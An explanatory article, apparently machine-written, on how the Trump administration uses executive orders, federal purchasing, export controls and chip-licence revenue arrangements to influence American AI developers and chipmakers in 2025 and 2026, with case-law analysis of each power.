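# How the Trump administration uses executive orders, federal purchasing and export controls to steer American AI developers

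## The legal powers a president can use on AI companies

No general US law requires a company to get a licence before it builds or releases an artificial intelligence (AI) model. In 2025 and 2026, President Donald Trump's administration still changed what American AI companies sell, whom they sell it to and which contract terms they accept. It mainly used executive orders, which are the president's written instructions to federal agencies; procurement, which is the government's buying of goods and services; and export controls, which restrict what companies may send abroad or share with foreigners. The companies affected include AI chipmakers such as Nvidia and developers of frontier models (those at or near the highest level of capability at the time) such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

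On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to give the government early access to their most capable models. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) pointed out that the order disclaims any mandatory licensing of new models but does not say what happens to a developer that declines to take part. Ten days later Anthropic disabled access to two of its models because the government had ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. The government did not publish that order, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identified the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) of 2018 as its most likely legal basis.

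Within two weeks, the administration had disclaimed a power to license AI models and effectively taken two of them off the market. Congress has given the president broad powers over federal purchasing and exports, but no power to license AI. Most of the disputes of these two years are about how much those older powers allow him to do.

### What an executive order can do

The Constitution does not mention executive orders, and no statute defines them or gives the president a general power to issue them, though everyone accepts that he may. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a report from Congress's research arm, the Congressional Research Service, explains that an order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated to him. A later president can usually revoke an order by signing a new one.

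Most executive orders tell agencies how to use authority they already have. They affect private companies indirectly, when an agency writes a rule, refuses a licence or changes a contract. An order with no statute behind it is also weak in court. According to the Federal Judicial Center, federal courts in the 1940s dismissed several suits by people seeking extra wages promised by a wartime order, because Congress had not authorised the order and so it did not count as federal law.

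The Supreme Court set the outer limit on these powers in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, a few hours before a nationwide steel strike was due to begin, President Harry Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills. The company presidents stayed on to run them for the government. Truman reported the seizure to Congress twice, and Congress took no action. Two statutes allowed seizures under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them and called the procedure in one, the Defense Production Act, too cumbersome for the crisis. It relied instead on the president's general powers as chief executive and commander in chief. Justice Hugo Black, writing for the majority, held that these powers did not authorize the seizure. He reasoned that Truman's order, like a statute, announced a policy,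 laid down rules of conduct and let an official make more rules, which only Congress may do, in good times and bad.

Later courts have relied more on a concurrence by Justice Robert Jackson, which Richards sets out, than on Black's opinion. Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act, expressly or implicitly. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the result depends more on events than on theory. His power is at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress. Jackson put the steel seizure in this last category because Congress had provided other methods of seizure that Truman had not used.

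An order requiring every frontier developer to apply for a federal permit would at best fall in the "zone of twilight", where Congress has neither granted nor denied the president the power to act. The president would have to rely on the Constitution alone, and the justices who ruled on Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952 were more divided on that point than the result suggests. Justice Tom Clark thought that where Congress has laid down no procedure, the president's power depends on how grave the emergency is. Three dissenters would have upheld the seizure. A president who believed that a particular model posed an immediate danger could cite Clark. Still, six justices ruled against Truman during the Korean War, so government lawyers have a strong reason to look for a statute first.

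A company that wants to challenge an order normally sues the officials who carry it out. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) lets courts set aside unlawful or arbitrary agency action. The president is not an "agency" under the APA, but the departments that act on his instructions are.

### The government as buyer

The executive order *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting*, issued on April 30, 2026, is typical of those on federal purchasing. It directs agencies to use fixed-price contracts by default, and companies encounter the change when they bid. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *New Executive Order Directs Agencies to Default to Fixed-Price Contracting* (2026), advised contractors that until formal rules or binding guidance were issued, the order's practical effect would depend on how agencies applied it. Such rules go in the Federal Acquisition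 Regulation (FAR), the government-wide rulebook for purchasing. Morgan Lewis (2026), another law firm, reported that regulators were incorporating the requirements of recent executive orders into a general overhaul of the FAR.

Most such orders rest on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, usually called the Procurement Act. Congress passed it after a commission under former president Herbert Hoover found waste and a lack of central direction in federal buying. The act lets the president prescribe policies he considers necessary for an "economical and efficient system" of procurement, provided they are consistent with the act. Presidents have interpreted this power broadly. The Congressional Research Service's 2012 report, *Presidential Authority to Impose Requirements on Federal Contractors*, traced how presidents from Franklin Roosevelt to Barack Obama used contracts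 to pursue wider social and economic policy. About 22 per cent of American workers had employers subject to such requirements, so a president who can write any term into a federal contract can come close to regulating a large part of the economy.

Courts ask for a link between the contract term and the act's purpose, but the leading case shows how loose that link can be. In 1978 President Jimmy Carter set "voluntary" limits on wage and price rises, then had agencies require companies to certify their compliance for contracts above $5 million. Labour unions sued, and the trial judge ruled for them, worried that the government would pass over low bidders and pay more. In *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. Kahn* (1979), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reversed that ruling by six votes to three. It found a "sufficiently close nexus"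 to economy and efficiency. The court reasoned that the limits would hold down prices in negotiated contracts immediately and that slower inflation would save the government money later. Although the programme covered some $50 billion of purchases, the court declined to call it compulsory, because nobody has a right to a government contract. It added that its decision did not give the president unlimited power.

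Challengers seldom won on this ground over the next four decades. In *UAW–Labor Employment and Training Corporation v. Chao* (2003), the D.C. Circuit upheld an order by President George W. Bush that required contractors to post notices about workers' rights not to join a union. The order's theory was that better-informed workers are more productive. The court conceded that the link might seem tenuous and that one could argue the opposite "with a straight face", but found it sufficient under *Kahn*'s "lenient standards".

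A conflict with another statute is a more serious obstacle. In 1995, President Bill Clinton barred agencies from contracting with employers that permanently replaced lawful strikers. The Justice Department maintained in an opinion on the order that every court to consider the question had read the Procurement Act broadly. The D.C. Circuit nevertheless struck the order down in *Chamber of Commerce of U.S. v. Reich* (1996), because federal labour law left employers free to hire permanent replacements. Congress had recently considered, but not passed, a bill to remove that freedom. The court also rejected the government's argument that no court could review the order. In labour cases, the D.C. Circuit also distinguishes "proprietary" purchasing, where the government behaves like any other customer, from "regulatory" purchasing, where it uses its contracts to set a broad policy. The doctrine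 belongs to labour law, but the distinction is also useful for AI contracts.

The contractor vaccine mandate brought a stricter reading of the Procurement Act itself. In 2021 President Joe Biden ordered agencies to require COVID-19 vaccination of employees who worked on federal contracts or shared a workplace with those who did. In *Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022), the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, held that the order was probably unlawful, though it narrowed a nationwide injunction. The court reasoned in steps:

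- The act lets the president direct agencies in the use of their own statutory powers, so an order can stand only if the agencies have the power he tells them to use.
- Agencies may set "output-related standards" for the goods and services they buy. Nothing in the act contemplates basing every purchase on the health of the contractor's workforce.
- For a power of such economic and political weight, Congress must speak clearly, and it had not.

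The law firm Wiley's *Navigating a New Judicial Landscape* (2024) counted three appeals courts that had ruled against the mandate. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, ruled for it in 2023 but later vacated that decision because Biden had withdrawn the requirement. Wiley also described a Tenth Circuit decision that upheld Biden's minimum wage for contractors. Judge Allison Eid dissented, arguing that the Procurement Act is unconstitutional because it gives the president too much discretion. The law therefore differs somewhat across the country, and the Supreme Court has not settled it.

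For AI purchasing, the legally safest rule is one about the product. An agency that specifies how accurate a model must be, or what kind of answers it should give federal employees, is setting a standard for what it buys, which even the Eleventh Circuit's reading allows. A rule about how the developer treats its private customers, or about models the government never uses, depends on the much looser link accepted in *Kahn*. A court that followed *Georgia* would likely ask where Congress had approved such a rule.

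The Government Contractor's *How Presidential Power Over Procurement Can Be a Vehicle for Social Change* (2022) noted that the statute behind much of the buying by the Department of Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War) lacks the Procurement Act's "economical and efficient" wording, but that presidents cite the Act even for orders that cover defence contracts. Congress can also withdraw a power. When Obama's staff drafted an order in 2011 that would have made contractors disclose political donations, Congress barred defence agencies from demanding that information.

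Contract terms can also reach companies that don't sign with the government themselves. A "flow-down" clause requires the prime contractor, which holds the government contract, to include the same term in its agreements with subcontractors. Bush's notice requirement worked this way, and Carter's wage and price programme reached first-tier subcontractors whose contracts exceeded $5 million. Suppose a consultancy sells an agency a document-search service that runs on another company's model. If the clause covers such suppliers, the consultancy must get the model developer's agreement or find a different model, and the developer faces a federal term without having negotiated with the government. Separate statutes go further and let agencies exclude suppliers that pose a security risk. 10 U.S.C. § 3252 applies only to the Pentagon, while 41 U.S.C. § 4713 applies to agencies generally.

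### Export controls

Export controls apply to everyone, while federal purchasing power affects only companies that want federal business, directly or through a customer. Under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), the Department of Commerce controls "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The controls cover physical goods such as chips, software, and technology, which here means the information needed to develop, produce or use a product. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) set out which items need a licence, depending on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and how they will use it. A licence permits a transaction that the rules otherwise forbid, and Commerce can refuse it or grant it with conditions.

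Commerce can sometimes extend export controls without a new public rule. It can send an "is informed" letter telling one company that a named item or transaction now requires a licence. According to Just Security, Commerce ordinarily writes privately to an exporter when it finds that certain exports may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. It has done this fairly regularly for chips and chip-making equipment bound for China, often as a first step towards a public restriction. A letter is fast and can stay secret, so the recipient's competitors may not know it exists, or whether the same reasoning would apply to their products.

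Export controls also apply inside the United States. The law treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". If a laboratory in California shows controlled source code to an engineer on a work visa, it may need a licence, as if it had e-mailed the code to her home country. AI laboratories employ many foreign persons, a category that excludes permanent residents under this rule.

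Courts have little power to review Commerce's export controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), at 50 U.S.C. § 4821, exempts the department's export functions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), except in certain penalty proceedings. Commerce therefore does not have to give notice and take public comments before making a rule. The exemption also covers the APA's chapter on judicial review, so a company that loses a licence cannot challenge the decision under that chapter as arbitrary or badly reasoned. A National Academies study of an earlier statute, the Export Administration Act of 1979, found that it was the only major export control law with such an exemption from review. In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, concluded that the exemption was unnecessary and urged Congress to repeal it, but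 Congress included it in the 2018 act.

A company can still challenge an export control decision in court by bringing a constitutional claim or by arguing that Commerce has plainly exceeded the statute. The D.C. Circuit accepted an argument of the second kind in *Dart v. United States* (1988), under the 1979 act. But judges have almost no basis for overturning a decision just because they suspect Commerce misjudged a risk, which makes export control the hardest of these powers to contest.

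### Limits from the First Amendment

The First Amendment bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech, even when a statute gives the president the power to act, and companies can invoke it. It plainly protects an AI developer's public criticism of government policy, but it is less certain whether the design of a model or the rules for its use count as speech.

The Supreme Court has limited the conditions the government can attach to public money. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), Congress had offered funds to groups fighting HIV/AIDS abroad only if they adopted a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The Court held this condition unconstitutional because the government may decide what its money pays for, but may not use the money to control what a recipient says outside the funded programme. Chief Justice John Roberts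 admitted that the line is hard to draw, since the government can always describe the programme broadly enough to include the condition. The case concerned grants and applies imperfectly to purchases, but by analogy, an agency would face far less legal risk in specifying the answers of a chatbot it buys than in requiring the developer to profess the same views in public.

The government can also violate the First Amendment by retaliating against a contractor for its speech, even if the contract contains no objectionable term. Keen Umbehr hauled rubbish for a Kansas county and criticised its governing board in the local press, and the board ended his contract. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects independent contractors much as it protects public employees. The contractor must first show that its speech on a matter of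 public concern was a substantial reason for the termination. The government can then win by proving that it would have ended the contract anyway, or that its legitimate interests as a contracting party outweigh the speech. The Court left open whether a bidder with no existing relationship with the government has the same protection, so a developer that already holds a contract has a stronger claim than one seeking its first.

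Officials can also pressure third parties. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, New York's chief financial regulator, Maria Vullo, urged insurers and banks to reconsider their ties with the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group. According to the NRA, she also told executives at one insurer that she would be lenient about unrelated violations if the company stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. Officials may criticise and persuade, but they may not coerce private parties into punishing or suppressing speech on the officials' behalf. Whether a statement crosses that line depends on its wording and tone, the official's power over the listener, whether the listener took it as a threat, and whether it mentioned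 adverse consequences.

The government can decline to buy a product whose terms it dislikes, as any customer can, but penalising the seller over those terms can be legally doubtful. In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of Claude, and Anthropic wanted to keep a few limits. Anthropic would have had little to complain about if the Pentagon had chosen another supplier. Instead, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026), in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*, judged that this went beyond section 3252, which concerns only the products and services that reach the Pentagon. If a defence contractor uses Claude only for its private clients, forbidding that use does nothing to improve what the Pentagon buys. It does deprive Anthropic of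 customers, and a court would want to know whether that was the purpose.

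## Chip licences for a share of sales, and the programme to promote American AI abroad

The administration has used export licensing more openly than its other powers to raise money. It has done so with AI accelerators, the processors that developers run by the thousand to train and operate large models. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. The United States has restricted their sale to China since 2022. Trump kept restrictions but allowed exceptions for two Nvidia chips, the H20 and the much more powerful H200, on the understanding that the government would get a share of the proceeds.

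### The AI Diffusion Rule and its rescission

A week before Trump took office in January 2025, Commerce issued the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world. Eighteen close partners, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could still buy more or less freely, while China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo could buy almost nothing. Most other countries, including India, Israel and the Gulf states, had a national cap on how many they could buy.

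The rule set the caps in "total processing performance" (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The standard cap for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million TPP per country, or roughly 50,000 H200s. Governments could negotiate for more, and approved data-centre operators had separate allowances.

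The rule also required a licence to export the weights of the largest closed models. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The control applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and exempted those whose weights the developer had published.

Most of these requirements would have taken effect on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. It objected that the rule burdened companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. But the text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, until the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally removed it.

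The Diffusion Rule also included some industrial policy. For example, it required American cloud companies with the broadest approval to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. But its formula was public, so governments and companies could work out how it applied to them. The Trump administration has preferred to negotiate country by country. On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department (2026) announced that it would authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028, with 100,000 for QAI, the national AI company, and 200,000 for data centres that American companies operate there. The deal sets requirements for physical security, remote access and customer checks, which BIS will monitor. Commerce also cited Qatar's promise of an economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion and America's trade surplus with the country, though neither affects whether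 unauthorised users might get the chips.

### Fifteen per cent of H20 sales

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to stay within limits that Commerce had tightened in 2023. The chip has a TPP of about 2,400, less than a sixth of the H200's, but its fast memory makes it useful for running trained models.

On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia, without publishing a rule, that it now needed a licence to export its H20 chip to China because of the risk that the chip would end up in a supercomputer there. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments. In July the company said officials had promised it licences after all. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology, and he linked the reversal to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets.

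The licences arrived in August, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump. Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20 per cent of the sales and that Huang had negotiated him down to 15. AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, accepted the same share for its own China chip, the MI308. The White House press secretary said that Commerce was still working out the legality and the mechanics.

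The arrangement probably never raised much. Nvidia told investors at the end of August 2025 that officials had "expressed an expectation" of 15 per cent, that no regulation required it, and that the company had not yet shipped anything under the new licences. Meanwhile, Chinese regulators were questioning the H20's security and discouraging companies from buying it. Nvidia reported about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter to late October. Fifteen per cent of that is about $7.5 million, but neither Nvidia nor the Commerce Department appears to have reported the payment.

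### Twenty-five per cent of H200 sales

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the government would take 25 per cent of the sales. A legal commentary on JD Supra called this a "fee". ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* reported that Trump cited American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers as his reasons.

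The licensing rule that followed in January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), has no payment term. It replaced a presumption of denial for applications to export to China with case-by-case review. The change applies to chips with total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, which includes Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X but not Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. The bureau issued the rule under the Export Control Reform Act and skipped public comment, as the statute allows.

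Several of the conditions are ordinary security measures. The exporter must certify that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, describe how the customer will screen its own users, and list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places. A laboratory in the United States with no financial stake in the deal must test samples from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than stated in the application.

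Other conditions protect American buyers. Exports must not delay any order from a customer in the United States or divert factory capacity from chips meant for American users. For any given chip, the total computing power sent to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the manufacturer has shipped for use in the United States. BIS also defended these terms on security grounds, saying it wanted to ensure that China's computing capabilities would not overtake America's. That argument is reasonable if the controls are meant to preserve a lead, though the same terms would also help American cloud companies that are short of chips.

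In the same week, Trump imposed the 25 per cent as an import tariff on certain advanced chips. He used section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The tariff used the same performance thresholds as the licensing rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The testing requirement allows an import tariff to apply to chips made in Taiwan and sold to China. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. To qualify for case-by-case review, Nvidia has to bring the chips to the United States for testing before they go to China, and the US importer owes the duty. Shipping straight from Taiwan would avoid the tariff, but Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) pointed out that exports from abroad still face a presumption of denial. Customs law ordinarily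 refunds most of the duty on goods that are re-exported, so the tariff raises much money only if exporters cannot claim that refund.

### What Nvidia sold, and the policy in late 2026

China turned out to be the main obstacle to sales. On the day BIS released the January rule, Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, was already saying China was rejecting the H200. Washington had licensed more buyers by July, but Li (2026) called deliveries negligible in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. The first deliveries approved by Beijing reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's American licence was thought to allow up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside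 mainland China.

Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave the first substantial sales figure on November 17, 2026. She said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter to October 25, but was no longer shipping them. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported that Nvidia had left such sales out of its forecast. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters article carried by Ya Libnan, put the number of approved Chinese buyers at ten and reported that about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing would not let them in.

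A 25 per cent duty on $2.4 billion would be $600 million. This is only a rough guide to what the government collected, because the duty is based on the declared import value and is due when the chips enter the United States, which may be in a different quarter from the sale. Commerce does not appear to have published a total.

Kress did not explain the halt. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) presented it as Nvidia's own decision, made to avoid provoking the US government further. Huang had resigned days earlier, in part over an affair with the head of a company under investigation for smuggling Nvidia chips into China. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) that "national security dynamics" were changing the company's market. But China's refusal to admit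 the chips might have been reason enough for Nvidia to stop selling them there.

Washington tightened its own rules in the same week. Since November 19, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the centre will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule does not cover the recommendation systems that online shops and social networks use. It also adds a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explained that American-owned buyers in those five countries are exempt if the exporter files reports, which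 gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones.

BIS seems to have been reluctant to take credit for the rule. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super Intelligence", or SI, has been the administration's official name for AI since autumn 2026.) The January policy on the H200 remains in force in early December 2026, so the United States still allows Nvidia to sell the chip to China, although China mostly refuses it and Nvidia has stopped selling it there.

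### The case against charging for a licence

The legal argument against the 15 per cent arrangement has a statutory part and a constitutional part. It runs as follows:

1. ECRA, at 50 U.S.C. § 4815(c), bars any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application.
2. Trump said publicly that he had asked for the money in return for his approval, so the payment was connected with the government's consideration of Nvidia's application.
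3. Even if ECRA allowed the charge, the Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State". Congress cannot tax exports, so it cannot authorise the president to do so.
4. A charge counts as a tax, whatever the government calls it, unless it fairly matches the cost of a service to the exporter. The Supreme Court applied this test in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), when it struck down a harbour charge on exports because the charge depended on the value of the cargo and not on the use of the port.
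5. Fifteen per cent of revenue depends entirely on the value of the sales and has nothing to do with the cost of reviewing a licence.

The government has a decent reply on the statute. Section 4815(c) reads most naturally as a ban on filing fees, and a payment due only after a licensed sale is arguably a condition that Commerce may attach to a licence. Even on this reading, Commerce would still need a provision of ECRA that lets it raise revenue.

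Government lawyers could defend the payments under the Constitution by arguing that Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay, and that a voluntary payment is not a tax. Courts accepted a similar argument for Carter's wage and price limits because nobody has a right to a government contract. The comparison is weak because here the government is deciding whether one private company may sell to another, rather than buying anything itself. The Supreme Court has also been suspicious of payments for permits in land-use cases. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), it held that money demanded in return for a building permit must relate to the harm the project would cause and be roughly proportionate to it.

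The H200 tariff is much easier to defend. The Constitution allows taxes on imports, and in *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976) the Supreme Court held that section 232 lets the president charge licence fees on imported oil. A challenger would have to persuade a court to look at the tariff's practical effect. Trump's proclamation exempts chips for American data centres and several other domestic uses, so the duty falls largely on chips imported for re-export. A court would probably have to decide without a direct precedent whether a chip from Taiwan that stops in the United States for testing is an article "exported from any State".

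A court may never rule on whether the charge is lawful. A plaintiff in federal court must show an injury of its own, which rules out most taxpayers and members of Congress. A competing chipmaker would struggle to show that a charge on its rival harmed it. Nvidia and AMD have standing, but they wanted the licences, and suing Commerce could lose them the goodwill they will need for the next ones. ECRA's exemption from the APA also closes the usual route to court. But *United States Shoe* began when an exporter that had paid the harbour charge sued for a refund. A similar suit, perhaps under a later administration, seems the most likely way for a court to decide the question.

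### What the payment does for security

If Nvidia sold $1 billion of licensed chips to China at an illustrative price of $25,000 each, the buyers would get 40,000 chips. The government would get $150 million at the H20 rate, or $250 million at the H200 rate if the customs value equalled the sale price. The payment would not change how many chips the buyers got or what they could do with them.

The payment does not by itself reduce the security risk. The January rule already caps the volume of chips directly, although the charge might also raise the price enough for Chinese companies to buy fewer. The government could spend the money on offsetting the danger, for instance by hiring more export inspectors, but tariff revenue goes to the Treasury's general fund, and nothing in the arrangement reserves it for enforcement. The laboratory tests have some security value, but Commerce could require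 them without the tariff.

So the payment makes little difference to the risk, and it gives the government a reason to accept more of it. Refusing the sale in this example would cost the Treasury $250 million, more than BIS's entire budget of about $190 million for fiscal year 2025. One can still defend the payment as a fair return to the public on a sale that is safe enough anyway, but only if officials first decide whether the sale is safe enough, without regard to the money.

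The government took a stake in Intel in the same month as the H20 deal, a move closer to conventional industrial policy. Trump had called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his past investments in Chinese companies. After the two met, the government agreed to buy about 10 per cent of Intel for $8.9 billion. The money came from grants for American chipmaking that Congress had funded but Intel had not yet received. The stake carries no board seat, and the government agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

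Intel did not pay for permission to export, so the bans on licence fees and export taxes don't apply. The legal doubt is whether Congress meant to let Commerce turn grants into shares. The conflict of interest is similar, however, because the government that licenses chip exports now owns part of one chipmaker and earns a percentage of others' sales.

### The American AI Exports Program

While it was bargaining over sales to China, the administration also tried to increase sales elsewhere. On July 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14320, directing the Commerce Department to promote "full-stack" packages of American AI to allies and partners. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* says the main aim is to reduce the world's reliance on systems from "adversarial nations".

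The Commerce Department set the terms in a call for proposals in the Federal Register (2026). A full-stack package must cover five layers: hardware, including chips and cloud services; data pipelines and labelling; AI models; cybersecurity; and applications for a particular field, such as healthcare or education. For instance, a foreign health ministry could get a records system, the model behind it and the data centre that runs it from the same group of suppliers. A buyer may take only some layers, but the group must be able to offer all five.

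The applicants are "pre-set" consortia, standing groups of companies that do not need to have a buyer yet. Each has a lead company, the "anchor member", which must be American and have no foreign parent. Other foreign companies may join, except those from "countries of concern" as Congress has defined them. The notice also sets two tests of how American a package is:

- **Hardware.** Commerce presumes that a package qualifies if at least 51 per cent of the hardware's value comes from manufacturing in the United States. A package that falls short is not automatically out.
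- **Models.** Americans must own and control at least 51 per cent of the company that owns the model. For an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, it is enough that an American company deploys and supports it, as long as the developer is not from a country of concern. An American consultancy could therefore build a package on a French open-weight model, but not on a Chinese one.

In exceptional cases, Commerce may also let a foreign company supply the main hardware or the model for a package meant for its own country.

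Selected packages go on a "menu" that American diplomats and trade officials present to foreign buyers, and they may get priority for federal finance. The order uses powers that three agencies already have. The Export-Import Bank can offer loans and loan guarantees, the Development Finance Corporation can take equity stakes and insure against political risks such as expropriation, and the Trade and Development Agency can pay for feasibility studies. Each agency still applies its own lending standards.

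Every resulting sale must comply with export controls. Applicants have to identify the items, destinations and uses that might need a licence, and describe how they will comply. Selection can move their licence applications up the queue, but under the notice it does not guarantee approval. The same commerce secretary oversees both the International Trade Administration, which promotes the package, and BIS, which decides whether the chips may be exported.

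Applications were still open when the government issued its June 12 order on Anthropic's models. Commerce had 78 applications when the window closed on June 30. An official told the news agency IANS that this was three times the number expected (*US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*, 2026), and officials also worried about having too few staff.

In November Commerce selected 33 consortia. Prokerala's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) counted 19 companies leading them, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, and stressed that selection is not an export contract. Salesforce, a maker of business software, leads another. According to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026), Salesforce's package runs on both its own models and other developers' models. A frontier developer can therefore benefit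 from the programme without leading a consortium if another company's package uses its model. Since November 30, companies have also been able to apply for help with a single deal, for which they need to supply only the layers it requires.

### Whether American sales keep buyers on American technology

The administration justifies both the chip sales and the exports programme by arguing that they keep foreign buyers dependent on American technology. Engineers write software for the chips they have, and most AI software runs best on Nvidia's, so moving to another supplier takes time and money. The administration argues that if the United States refuses to sell, foreign buyers will turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, which will use the income to improve their products. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, made the point more cautiously in a bureau statement,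 saying that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, went further and called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country".

AI developers disagreed about export controls. Anthropic supported the Diffusion Rule and in April 2025 asked the government to tighten parts of it and spend more on enforcement. It described smugglers hiding chips in fake baby bumps and among live lobsters, which Nvidia dismissed as "tall tales". After the H200 decision, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared selling such chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. In its March 2025 suggestions for the administration's AI plan, OpenAI had also proposed keeping China out, while opening the top tier to more countries. But in August 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said export controls alone probably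 would not work, because China could find ways around them or build its own factories.

Nvidia wants to sell more chips, and Anthropic and OpenAI compete with Chinese developers that would be stronger if they had them. These financial interests don't show who is right, but they are a reason to check the companies' arguments against what has happened since.

So far, the Chinese market has not borne out the argument about dependence. Beijing restricted imports of the H200 even though Chinese companies wanted more computing power. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build up demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia. Beijing's restrictions are also the main reason that the large-scale sales Amodei feared have not happened. Technopolis News also reported that every leading Chinese model shows signs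 of training on Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. If so, remote access and smuggling may matter more than the licensed trade, which would support the approach of the November rule.

The argument is stronger for countries such as Qatar, which have no comparable chip industry to protect and can choose between American and Chinese suppliers. But it is hard to know whether the government's help changes anything there. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned that the programme could approve deals that companies would have pursued anyway. Microsoft and IBM, for example, were selling abroad long before the programme existed. The call for proposals partly addresses this concern by favouring markets where American support could persuade a buyer not to choose a supplier in a country of concern. However,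 Commerce may select a package for any foreign market, and applicants don't have to name a buyer.

Commerce also kept broad discretion. It does not score proposals by a fixed formula or limit how many it can select, and it must designate any it finds to be in the national interest. A rejected company may revise and resubmit its proposal, but has no published score to compare with anyone else's. This matters most to a developer already in a dispute with the administration, which would find it hard to show that the dispute was the reason for its rejection.

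## Federal purchasing rules on how AI models behave

Since July 2025, the federal government has tried to use its contracts to influence how AI models answer questions. The policy began as a short presidential order against "woke AI". White House guidance and two public drafts followed, and the policy became a contract clause in October 2026, after officials had removed most of its political wording.

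### The July 2025 order

Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on July 23, 2025, the same day he launched the exports programme. The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), bars agencies from buying large language models (LLMs) unless they were developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

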